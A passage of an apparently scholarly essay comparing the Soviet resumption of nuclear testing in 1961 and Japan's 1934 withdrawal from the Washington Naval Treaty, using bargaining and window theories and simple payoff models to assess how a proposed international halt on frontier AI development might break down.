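# When States Abandon Weapons Limits at a Strategic Opportunity: The Soviet Tests of 1961, Japan's Naval Treaty Exit, and Halts on AI

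## The two agreements, and what counts as a breakout

Arms control agreements limit how many weapons a state may hold, what kinds it may build, or whether it may test them. Most depend on consent, which a government can withdraw. Twice in the twentieth century, a major power openly abandoned a working limit on its most valued weapons. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the battleships of five navies. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, after it, the United States and Britain had all refrained from testing for almost three years. A possible explanation for both decisions, which would need to be checked against the records, is that leaders saw a strategic window, a period in which they believed that acting would bring an advantage they would not get by acting later.

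The question has come up again because several researchers have proposed an AI halt, an agreement between states to stop or cap the development of more capable AI systems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such an agreement might end. Finke assumes a cap on the computing power used to train a system, and also considers limits on capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks unaided. Either version needs a halt trigger, the condition at which the halt takes effect, such as a measured capability or an amount of computing power. A trigger high enough to allow today's useful systems will tend to take effect just when further development offers the most benefit, and so when a government has most to gain by leaving. Finke also assumes that no party can switch off another's computers, so the main reason to comply is the damage a violation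 would do to a state's reputation. The moratorium and the naval treaties had no outside enforcer either.

### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

A moratorium is a pause in an activity such as weapons testing. Several states often declare one in parallel, without a treaty. The moratorium that began in 1958 grew out of alarm about fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air explosions scatter over long distances. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from one of them, the American "Bravo" shot of 1954, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death. President Dwight Eisenhower was personally interested in a halt, but his Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to preserve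 the American lead in weapons technology.

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, made the first move by decreeing a unilateral halt to all Soviet nuclear tests. The decree left the Soviet government free to resume testing if other nuclear powers continued. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, repeated this condition to the Chinese premier a few days later in his *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958). He also argued for haste, because only three states had the bomb and agreement would become harder once others got it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), the United States replied at once that a Soviet promise offered no assurance against cheating.

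The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer. Khrushchev complained of more than thirty American explosions between 28 April and 26 July, and declared that Western tests had released the Soviet Union from its undertaking. The Soviet mission circulated his remarks at the United Nations in Arkadev's *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958). On his reading, the first Soviet halt had lapsed within five months.

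Scientists from eight countries had meanwhile met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect a secret test. They compared air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. According to Burr and Montford's summary, the scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection, and diplomats argued over both questions for years.

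The American offer came the day after the experts finished. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* (1958) proposed talks from 31 October and a suspension of American tests for one year from their opening, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. A treaty could then extend the suspension a year at a time, provided inspection was working and wider arms control was progressing. Khrushchev accepted the date but called a one-year pause meaningless, because the next series of tests took exactly that long to prepare. He had a point, since such a short pause does little to slow a testing programme.

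All three powers held last-minute tests during September and October. The United States stopped on 31 October with its series incomplete, and Britain stopped too. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, announced that the Soviet Union had continued testing at a second site after the talks opened. In his view this relieved the United States of any obligation, but he would keep to the suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests then ceased, and the mutual restraint dates from the first days of November 1958.

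The Geneva talks lasted into early 1962 without producing a treaty. American negotiators wanted inspectors on the ground to tell earthquakes from explosions. Soviet negotiators wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at the control posts, and at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over inspections. By the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, and a further moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for the heads of government to settle in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Soviet territory, which ended the chance of an agreement in Paris.

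So the pause rested on separate national statements, not a signed text, and by 1960 these statements did not match. In August 1959 the United States and then Britain extended their suspensions to 31 December. The next day, Time magazine reported, the Soviet Union announced that it would not test until somebody else did. *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gives more specific wording from the Soviet news agency Tass. The government would not resume "if the Western Powers do not resume tests", and only a resumption by them would free it from the pledge. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), of 29 December, let the American commitment expire. The United States now considered itself free to resume testing, but promised to announce any resumption beforehand. It would continue weapons research and laboratory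 work in the meantime.

The penalty for breaking either promise was blame. India's government had said in a July 1961 memorandum that any state that resumed testing would become "primarily responsible" for making the whole situation worse. Stevenson (1961), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*, wanted President Kennedy to ask the Indian prime minister whether India still stood by that statement.

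France had taken no part in the pause, and on 13 February 1960 it exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert. Physics Today's *France goes nuclear* (2015) puts the yield at 70 kilotons. Three more tests followed at the same site, Reggane, according to the table in *France's Nuclear Tests*. France was a Western power in the ordinary sense, so a literal reader of the 1959 pledge could hold that the first French test freed the Soviet Union to resume testing. A narrower reading takes the phrase to mean only the American and British governments, which were negotiating with Moscow at Geneva. This fits the context better, because the same Soviet statement offered an immediate treaty to those two governments alone, but the wording did leave Moscow an argument. Neither reading explains why the Soviet Union resumed testing when it did, more than eighteen months after the first French explosion.

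Tass broadcast the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961, according to the US Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The White House (1961) condemned the decision about two hours later, emphasizing fallout and the danger of nuclear war. The moratorium ended on 1 September.

### The Washington and London naval treaties

The naval limits had a much firmer legal basis. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17 August 1923, when they deposited their ratifications. It mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the tonnage ceilings as 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan,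 and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three figures are in the proportion 5:5:3, so Japan's naval ratio, its permitted tonnage as a share of the American or British, was 60 per cent. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and apart from a few listed exceptions, no signatory could start building one for ten years from November 1921.

These terms required the signatories to give up ships they had already begun building. The scrapping lists include thirteen unfinished American capital ships and six Japanese ones, although each navy could convert two hulls due for scrapping into aircraft carriers.

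Japanese strategists doubted that 60 per cent would be enough to win the fleet battle anticipated in both Japanese and American war plans. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister and senior Japanese delegate, obtained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific in exchange for accepting the ratio. The freeze, set out in Article XIX, covered Hong Kong, Japan's outlying islands from the Kuriles down to Formosa (now Taiwan), and the American islands in the Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. Without forward bases for resupply, an American fleet would be weaker by the time it reached Japanese waters. The ratio thus understated Japan's strength close to home, and leaving the treaty would end the freeze on American bases as well as the cap on Japan's battleships.

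The Washington treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930 did so for the three largest navies, and it also barred them from starting any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the text. Together the two treaties fixed these limits, in thousands of tons:

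| Class of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525 | 525 | 315 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135 | 135 | 81 | 60% |
| Cruisers, guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180 | 146.8 | 108.4 | 60% |
| Cruisers, smaller guns (1930) | 143.5 | 192.2 | 100.45 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150 | 150 | 105.5 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 100% |

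Across all the classes limited in 1930, Japan was allowed just under 70 per cent of the American tonnage. Heavy cruisers were the contentious class, because admirals on both sides thought them essential in battle. Article 18 softened Japan's 60 per cent limit in this class by slowing the American programme. The United States planned to have fifteen of its eighteen heavy cruisers by 1935 and could not complete the last before 1938. Japan would therefore have about 72 per cent of the American tonnage in this class in 1935, and its share would then fall. A planner in Tokyo could see this from the treaty, though that does not show that anyone acted on it.

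The London treaty also let a party exceed its limits without leaving the treaty. Under Article 21, a party could do so if it judged that an outside power's shipbuilding materially affected its security. It had to notify the other parties first, and they could then raise their own limits in proportion.

Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936. If no party had given notice of withdrawal two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. This notice period, the time between announcing withdrawal and being free of the limits, was the only real obstacle to leaving. A departing state did not have to give reasons. Its notice ended the treaty for all five parties, who then had to meet in conference within a year. The main London limits on ships expired without notice on 31 December 1936, and the parties were to meet in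 1935 to frame a replacement.

Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, delivered the notice on 29 December 1934. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German survey of treaties, prints the notice's full text, which cites Article XXIII and gives no grounds. Finke places the notice at the end of a "24-year period", but the treaty contains no such period. Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after signing the treaty, and the treaty lapsed within fifteen. The error affects the lessons drawn from the case, because a limit that holds for 24 years before anyone leaves looks much sturdier than one that a party leaves on the first permitted date.

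Japan chose to leave on the first permitted date and gave notice with two days to spare. Missing the deadline would have delayed its exit only slightly, because notice in mid-January 1935 would have ended the treaty in mid-January 1937. The deadline can explain why Saito called at the State Department that week, but not why Japan wanted to be out at the earliest opportunity.

### Breakout, cheating and lawful withdrawal

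In a breakout, a state openly resumes what a limit had stopped. A state cheats when it secretly violates an agreement while publicly remaining in it. Lawful withdrawal is a breakout that uses the agreement's own exit provision.

Cheating and breakout call for different defences. A state needs detection to guard against cheating, and the Geneva negotiators spent most of their effort on it, working on control posts and inspection quotas. But the Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, with a radio broadcast. Defence against a breakout depends on the response lag, which is the time between one side's move and its rival matching it.

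Both the Soviet Union and Japan broke out, but in different ways. The Soviet government dropped a pledge and tested within two days of saying so. That would have satisfied the promise Eisenhower made in December 1959, which was only to announce any test beforehand, but the Soviet government had promised more. Japan used an exit clause. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) regretted the decision but conceded that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty, and pointed out that the limits stayed in force for two more years. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, according to Saito's covering note in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, and acted alone after they declined.

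How much warning a state gives before leaving an agreement affects what kind of advantage it can hope to exploit. With two days' warning, a state can exploit a short-lived advantage if its preparations are already complete. Japan's two years' warning gave rivals time to approve funding and draw up designs, so any advantage it expected to use after 1936 had to survive their reaction.

### Four checks for a window case

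A closing window is a strategic window that leaders expect to end soon because a rival is catching up or pulling ahead. Calling a breakout a window case is a claim about what leaders believed when they decided. The results of the breakout cannot settle that claim, because a state may profit from a move it made for other reasons, or act on a window that never existed. The claim needs evidence on four points.

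1. Leaders saw an advantage. They expected that resuming would improve their position against a rival. Resentment at an unequal limit is a different motive, even where it leads to the same decision.
2. They expected the advantage to pass. A lasting advantage is a reason to leave at some point, but it gives no reason to hurry.
3. They prepared for it. Crews readied test sites, or designers drew up ships beyond the limits, before the announcement. This is weak evidence taken alone, because governments hedge. The United States said openly in 1959 that its weapons work would continue during the pause.
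4. They timed the decision by it. The date has to follow from the expected advantage and not from some other pressure. This will usually be the hardest point to establish. In 1934 a treaty deadline was approaching, and in 1961 the superpowers were in the middle of a crisis over West Berlin.

Papers that officials wrote for one another before the decision are the best evidence on all four points, and public explanations are much weaker evidence. Saito assured Washington in his note that Japan had no intention of proceeding to "naval aggrandisement", but a government that did intend it would have had every reason to say the same.

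## What theory says about limits on weapons that are gaining value

### Promises and shifts in power

Saito's assurance was hard to believe because nothing would hold Japan to it once the treaty had lapsed. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two states would both gain from a bargain, but at least one will later have reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) used the idea to explain why states sometimes fight costly wars over disputes they could have settled by negotiation.

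The version closest to a closing window is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the balance shifts further. In Fearon's model, state A is rising and state B is declining. In every period A proposes how to divide whatever they are disputing, and B accepts or fights. A would win a war today with probability p₁, and from the next period on with a higher probability p₂. Even if A offers B everything today, it will later demand as much as its new strength allows, and B knows this. Both states value a gain next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now, and a war would cost B an amount c. B does better to fight at once if

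δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side reflects how far power is about to shift, and the right side reflects how much a war would hurt B. If δ is 0.9, the formula multiplies that harm by only 0.01, partly because B would suffer the war once but live with worse terms in every later period.

The bargain can fail because B fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if B does not suspect A of planning an attack and both sides agree about the balance of power and understand each other's aims. Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack by Germany and Austria, but a stronger Russia could have pressed Austria anyway, so the promise was not worth making. One remedy is for the rising state to give up some of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", under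 which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

A commitment problem also arises when striking first brings a large advantage, and when the object in dispute is itself a source of power, such as strategic territory. Powell (2006) argues that these situations share one basic mechanism with preventive war. He also warns that "commitment problem" is an empty label if it only means that states cannot bind themselves, since that is always true of all states. To show that a commitment problem caused a state to break a pledge, one must therefore also show that what one side could gain by breaking it had changed or was about to change.

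This problem affects limits on weapons because weapons bring bargaining power. A state that gets ahead during a breakout can use its lead to demand more afterwards, and its rival must consider this when deciding how far to trust the limit.

### Windows and how leaders see them

Van Evera (1999), in *Causes of War*, calls such shifts in relative power "windows" and describes several ways they lead to war. A declining state may attack because it prefers war now to war later. It may rush its diplomacy and make mistakes. It may also give up on negotiation because it expects the rising state to break any agreement once strong enough. Van Evera counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably stemmed from windows or false perceptions of them.

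All of this could apply to leaving an arms limit without going to war. Leaders might leave early, skip consultations with their rivals, or dismiss a rival's pledge to stay. In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (2018) cites Robert Gilpin's argument that rising states believe their greater power entitles them to higher status. Such a state might also reject an unequal limit, even if it saw no need to hurry.

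In the same notes, Van Evera describes windows as "common in perception, rare in reality", and quotes Bismarck's view that preventive war usually amounts to committing suicide from fear of death. If Van Evera is right about windows, a historian who looks only at the actual balance of forces will miss most of the ones that influenced decisions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose staying in an agreement is worth 10 to a state in each period. An open race is worth 8 per period, because both sides pay for weapons that leave them roughly where they started. The discount factor δ is 0.9. Staying forever is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. A race that starts now and never ends is worth 80.

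A state that breaks out receives an amount *a* in each period of the response lag, while its rival is catching up, and 8 in every period after that. With a lag of one period, breakout is worth *a* plus a race that starts one period later, or *a* + 0.9 × 80. This beats staying if *a* + 72 exceeds 100, so *a* must be more than 28. Longer lags work the same way:

| Response lag | Value of the lead | Value of the race afterwards | Breakout pays if *a* exceeds |
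|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | *a* | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 28 |
| 2 periods | *a* + 0.9*a* = 1.9*a* | 0.81 × 80 = 64.8 | 35.2 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 18.5 |
| 4 periods | 3.439*a* | 0.6561 × 80 ≈ 52.5 | 47.5 ÷ 3.439 ≈ 13.8 |

If the rival takes four periods to match a breakout instead of one, the advantage a state needs to make breaking out worthwhile is roughly halved. If the rival can match it at once, the race starts immediately and is worth 80, so the state never gains by breaking out, however large *a* would have been.

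Now suppose the lag is one period and *a* is 30. Breakout is worth 102, compared with 100 for staying. If *a* will still be 30 next period, the state can collect 10 now and break out later, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 102 = 101.8, only 0.2 less than breaking out now. But if *a* will drop to 25, breaking out next period would be worth only 97, less than staying, so a state that waits loses the whole gain of 2. The expected drop makes the decision urgent, though the threshold is still 28.

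The reverse case matters more for weapons that are gaining value. If *a* is 30 now but will be 40 next period, leaving next period will be worth 112. Waiting is then worth 10 + 0.9 × 112 = 110.8 today, compared with 102 for leaving now. A state that expects its advantage to keep growing therefore does best to stay in the agreement and leave later. Its compliance until then is weak evidence that it will still comply when the advantage peaks.

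Its rival may not wait that long, though. Suppose that a state caught out by the other's breakout gets only 4 during the one-period lag and 8 afterwards, which is worth 4 + 72 = 76. If both leave together, the race starts at once and each gets 80. A state that is certain its rival is about to leave should therefore leave too, whatever the value of *a*. If it puts the probability of this at *q*, and otherwise expects the agreement to last, breakout pays when

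*a* > 28 − 4*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

The threshold falls from 28 to 24 at a probability of 50 per cent, and to 16 at 75 per cent. Above about 82 per cent, the state would leave even if it gained less per period from breakout than from staying.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. While *a* is below 28, both states do best if both stay, and only mutual suspicion can make them leave. Fearon doubts that suspicion alone explains many wars, because two states with nothing else dividing them could talk and reassure each other. Van Evera is equally sceptical, writing in his notes that reciprocal fear almost never happens, perhaps because states seldom see themselves as threatening and so do not expect others to fear them.

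Talking helps much less when *a* is above 28, because each state would then want to leave even if it trusted the other to stay. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot make them cooperate, because the loser does not survive to retaliate. A state that falls behind in an arms race usually does survive and can retaliate, so the prospect of a long race can still deter a breakout, as it does in the example when *a* is small.

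### Do states use their windows?

Lebow (1984), in *Windows of Opportunity*, objected that states often decline to use the windows open to them. Fearon, who takes windows seriously, offers some support for this. He points out that European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then.

Jack Levy's 1987 article on declining powers is usually cited on the other side. An MIT reading list summarizes it as showing that windows cause war and that preventive wars are common. Fearon cites it for a more modest point, that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. Both can be true if windows usually lead to war only in combination with another cause. In Fearon's account of 1914, fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but they seem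 to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

Another reply draws on Van Evera's emphasis on perception. A state that failed to notice its window did not decline to use it, so a list of unused opportunities drawn up in hindsight will exaggerate how often leaders held back. But this reply needs independent evidence of what leaders believed, because otherwise anyone can defend the theory by assuming that they perceived whatever would explain their behaviour. Van Evera's count of nine wars also cannot show how often a window leads to action, because it includes only cases that ended in war and leaves out the windows that states let pass.

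Most of this debate is about war, and a state risks much less by leaving an arms limit than by starting a war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, when it was far ahead in nuclear weapons, which seems to support Lebow. But Van Evera's notes list the United States of those years as a declining power that became more willing to risk war. A window too small to justify an attack might still justify belligerent diplomacy or a series of tests. Lebow's objection is a good reason not to infer a breakout from a window alone, but it does not show that windows played no part in the breakouts that happened.

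### Monitoring and compensation

For more than a decade, the naval treaties capped the ships that admirals valued most. They are a counterexample to the claim, in a paper from the US think tank NIPP (2026), that hostile states will not limit the capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) better explains which limits states accept. A limit needs enough monitoring to show that the other side is complying, but inspections can expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. In the paper's model, one state can pay to arm in any period and succeeds with some probability. A deal holds if the reward for complying, weighted by the chance that the rival would notice a violation, is at least as large as the expected gain from arming. Weapons that a state can build faster, or that would shift the balance of power further, therefore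 need closer monitoring. As weapons gain value, monitoring that was once enough to sustain a limit may become too weak.

Capital ships suited arms limits because they took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see them, so the Washington and London treaties needed no inspectors. Air forces were harder to limit, since factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and proper checks would have required inspections. The British Admiralty opposed inspections in 1932 because they might reveal that some of Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Inspections posed a greater risk to Iraq's government in the 1990s because the agency that concealed its weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who checked the programmes could learn how to get at him.

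Better inspection methods can ease the conflict. During the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing technical details of other missiles made there. Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1987 treaty to this kind of compromise, along with a Soviet reassessment of the risks.

Their model also implies, surprisingly, that the two sides can always make a deal if monitoring exposes no other secrets, however tempting it would be to arm. With perfect monitoring, the rival can respond just as quickly under the deal as it could without one. Both sides also save the cost of arming, and those savings can be used to reward compliance.

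This qualifies the worked example, which fixed the value of staying at 10 a period. With a one-period lag and an *a* of 30, breakout is worth 102, but concessions that raise the value of staying to 10.2 a period would remove the incentive to break out. The rival would get 8 a period in a race, so it could concede up to 2 a period without doing worse than it would in one. Conceding the full 2 would raise the value of staying to 12 a period, or 120 in total, which would offset an *a* of up to 48.

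But such a reward is less believable when the window for arming is closing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state has a new opportunity to arm in every period until it succeeds, so its rival has a reason to keep rewarding restraint. Once a window has closed, the rival can stop the rewards, and the state can foresee this. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described. The rival could instead make one large concession while the window is open, but it would have to recognize the danger in time.

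### What happens after a violation

Monitoring deters a state only if the state expects consequences when its rival detects a violation. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not stop a state that expects to come out ahead even if it is caught. He returned to the subject in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, while the test moratorium was still in force. He was mainly concerned with secret violations of a future test ban, but the question of what happens after detection is even more important for an open breakout, where there is nothing left to detect.

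Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarizes the answers Iklé considered. Economic and political sanctions might deter a cautious government but would have less effect on an adventurous one. They would also be hard to sustain, because the injured state might not want to risk more important long-term policies. Iklé thought little of world opinion, since "memory is so short". This suggests that a moratorium whose main penalty was blame would do little to deter violations.

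Iklé also distinguished two military responses to a violation. A restorative response returns the balance to what it was before the agreement. He considered this a poor deterrent because the violator gains if the violation succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, a bet he described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if there had never been an agreement.

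In the worked example, the rival's response is restorative, because it only brings back the ordinary race worth 8 a period. If the rival instead built up so much that the violator got only 7 a period, the later race would be worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 with a one-period lag, and *a* would have to exceed 37 instead of 28. But Iklé called such a response a "double sacrifice", because the injured state has to spend more on defence and also accept a higher risk of military competition. It may be less willing to do both when the time comes, and a violator who expects this will take the threat less seriously.

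Democracies may find it hard even to restore the balance promptly. According to NIPP's paper, Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the arms control process. The paper is plainly hostile to arms control, but its point is serious. A government's reluctance to respond adds to the response lag just as much as slow shipyards or unprepared test sites do.

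### Matching a defector quickly

A state can shorten the lag by preparing its response in advance. In his notes, Van Evera asks what arrangements disarmament would require so that each side could break out equally fast. Aarne and Petrie (2025) take up a similar question for AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They discuss agreements that rely on a proposed security processor inside each AI chip, which could prove to others how the chip has been used.

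The processors could support two kinds of agreement. In the first, they only verify what each side is doing, so a state that catches its rival cheating can immediately lift the restrictions on its own chips. In the second, they block forbidden computations, but a state that secretly found a way around the block could pull ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the first kind would probably be more stable, even though it is easier to leave, because leaving first would bring a smaller lead.

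They support this with a simple model in which continued cooperation is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in disaster for both sides, and *p* is the chance that the first to defect goes on to win, defection does not pay as long as

W × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

With Aarne and Petrie's values of 1.5 for W and 0.1 for *d*, the agreement is stable if *p* is below 0.74. A rival that matches the defection almost at once keeps *p* close to 0.5, which makes defecting worth only about 0.68. Fast matching removes much of the gain, and the shared danger of an uncontrolled race lowers the value of defecting further.

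The result depends heavily on W, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, *p* has to stay below about 0.56. If it is worth more than about 2.2 times as much, a state would rather take even odds in a race than stay in the agreement, and matching cannot help. The worked example excludes this possibility by assuming both sides lose from a race. That assumption may not hold for a weapon that is gaining value, particularly if leaders think the winner's advantage will be permanent.

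The model has other weaknesses. It covers secret cheating but not announced withdrawal, and it treats losing the race as being as bad as a shared disaster. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer defeat by humans to destruction by AI, which could make defection more tempting than it is in the model. They also warn that an agreement based on verification could collapse suddenly, because both sides would still own many chips they could switch to forbidden work.

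Older weapons are harder to match that quickly. Khrushchev said in 1958 that a test series took a year to prepare, which implies that a rival with nothing ready would lag by up to a year. Capital ships took several years to build. A notice period makes up for some of this delay, but only if the rival uses the time to prepare.

### What documents could confirm or refute

These theories offer several reasons for leaving a limit, and each should have left different traces in the papers that officials wrote beforehand.

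| Reason for leaving | What the papers should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing window | Estimates of a present lead, and of when the rival will erase it | Forecasts that the lead will last or grow, or no interest in the rival's response |
| Fear that the rival will leave first | Reports that the rival is about to leave, and plans to get ahead of it | Confidence that the rival intends to stay |
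| Decline under the limit | Forecasts that the rival will grow stronger even if both comply, and distrust of its later promises | Forecasts of a stable or improving position |
| Preference for an open race | Calculations that the state would do better without limits, even if the rival responds at once | Studies that expect the state to lose the race |
| Status | Demands for equality for its own sake, and refusal of better but still unequal terms | Willingness to accept lower rank in return for security |

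Governments can have more than one of these motives, and different officials may have argued for different ones. Historians can look for evidence that they would expect under only one explanation. Van Evera does this in his study of China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. Until mid-October, Chinese leaders moved troops openly and warned the United States not to advance. When they saw that American forces had exposed themselves to a surprise attack, they went quiet and concealed their strength. This sudden change and Chinese statements that the aim was to lure the Americans forward are much better evidence than secrecy alone, which would prove little because communist governments were usually secretive.

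The equivalent for a breakout is a link between its timing and leaders' estimates of how fast a rival is catching up. Leaders acting on a closing window should break out sooner when they learn that the rival is catching up faster, and should feel able to wait when they learn that it has fallen behind. Resentment or a treaty deadline would not easily explain such a link. If leaders chose the date before asking for the estimates, they probably used the window to justify a decision they had made for other reasons.

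## The record of the Soviet decision to resume testing in 1961

### Geneva, Vienna and the June pledge

The Geneva talks on a test ban resumed in the spring of 1961, and the new American delegate, Arthur Dean, brought concessions. Time reported that September that his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, had rejected them before Dean formally presented them. Tsarapkin also announced that Moscow would no longer accept a single neutral administrator for the inspections. It now wanted a "troika", with one member each from the communist, Western and neutral states, which would have given Moscow a veto. The United States had come down from 20 inspections a year to 12, while the Soviet Union offered three.

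In July 1961, Khrushchev explained to John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, why his position on a test ban had changed. He said the United Nations' conduct in the Congo had taught him not to trust its secretary-general, or anyone else who might act as master on Soviet soil. He had been ready to sign a ban earlier, when he trusted the Americans more. The Soviet notes of this talk are in *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), one of several records translated by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

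American officials came to suspect that Soviet delegates at Geneva had been so obstructive all year because Moscow had decided to test. Charles Stelle, the acting American representative there, argued this on 9 September, according to a chronology held by the advocacy group ICAAD. If Stelle was right, the decision dated from the spring. But the obstruction shows only that Moscow had stopped wanting the treaty, which could have happened without a decision to test, because the moratorium did not depend on a treaty.

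Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in early June. Khrushchev handed over a memorandum that tied a test ban to general and complete disarmament, a far more distant goal. The Soviet government later presented this link as a way to remove the obstacles to inspection, in a statement that its delegate circulated at the United Nations (Zorin, 1961, *Letter from the Permanent Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*).

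The quarrel over Berlin was more urgent. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops held it under occupation rights dating from 1945. Khrushchev wanted the Western powers to sign a peace treaty with East Germany, and he would sign one without them if they refused. In his view, the treaty would end the occupation rights and leave the Western powers to negotiate access with the East German government.

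At a rally in Moscow on 21 June, Khrushchev threatened to sign the treaty before the end of the year and said that the Soviet Union would resume testing as soon as the United States did (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). He later told McCloy that in Vienna he had given Kennedy the same warning about tests.

### The decision of early July

By 5 July, two weeks after Khrushchev's June pledge, the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had decided to test nuclear weapons. Khrushchev disclosed the decision that day to Chen Yi, a Chinese deputy premier who had stopped in Moscow on his way home from Geneva. Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961) is the best single source on the decision, because a Soviet official wrote it at the time and marked it top secret. It does not say when the Presidium decided, so Khrushchev may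 already have known when he made the pledge on 21 June that he would break it.

His main reason was Germany. He described the tests as part of the struggle to settle the German question, and as "a good means of pressure on the West". He also expected the new bomb to be either 50 percent more powerful at the same weight, or equally powerful and light enough to travel several thousand kilometres further. He said the test would shock pacifists and intellectuals, but that it would be stupid to give it up on their account. He did not tell Chen Yi that the United States was about to test, catching up or pulling ahead, and he did not mention the French tests.

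Khrushchev is unlikely to have invented a Presidium decision in front of Frol Kozlov, Alexei Kosygin, Anastas Mikoyan and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. His forecasts were also accurate. He expected the devices to be ready in six weeks to two months, and the first test came 58 days later. He said that the government would announce the tests beforehand and blame the imperialists, which it did. He did have some reason to exaggerate, because the Chinese leadership disliked the idea of a test ban and he wanted to look tough. He even joked that he was coming round to the Chinese view of the imperialists as paper tigers.

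On the same day, the Soviet government sent Washington a note about ending nuclear tests. Its mission circulated the note two days later in the United Nations document *Note Verbale from the Permanent Mission of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1961). Khrushchev was also willing to mislead about defence spending. He told Chen Yi that he would soon announce an increase as an answer to a speech by Kennedy, although he had approved it before Kennedy spoke. This is a good reason to be careful with any later Soviet claim that the tests were a response to something the West had done.

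### Sakharov's objection

Five days later Khrushchev summoned the nuclear weapons scientists to the Kremlin. Many came from Arzamas-16, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. The memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had contributed most to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, imply that the meeting took place on 10 July 1961. In a passage excerpted in Time's *Sakharov*, he recalls hearing his name on a foreign radio station on 10 July 1968, exactly seven years after he clashed with Khrushchev over testing.

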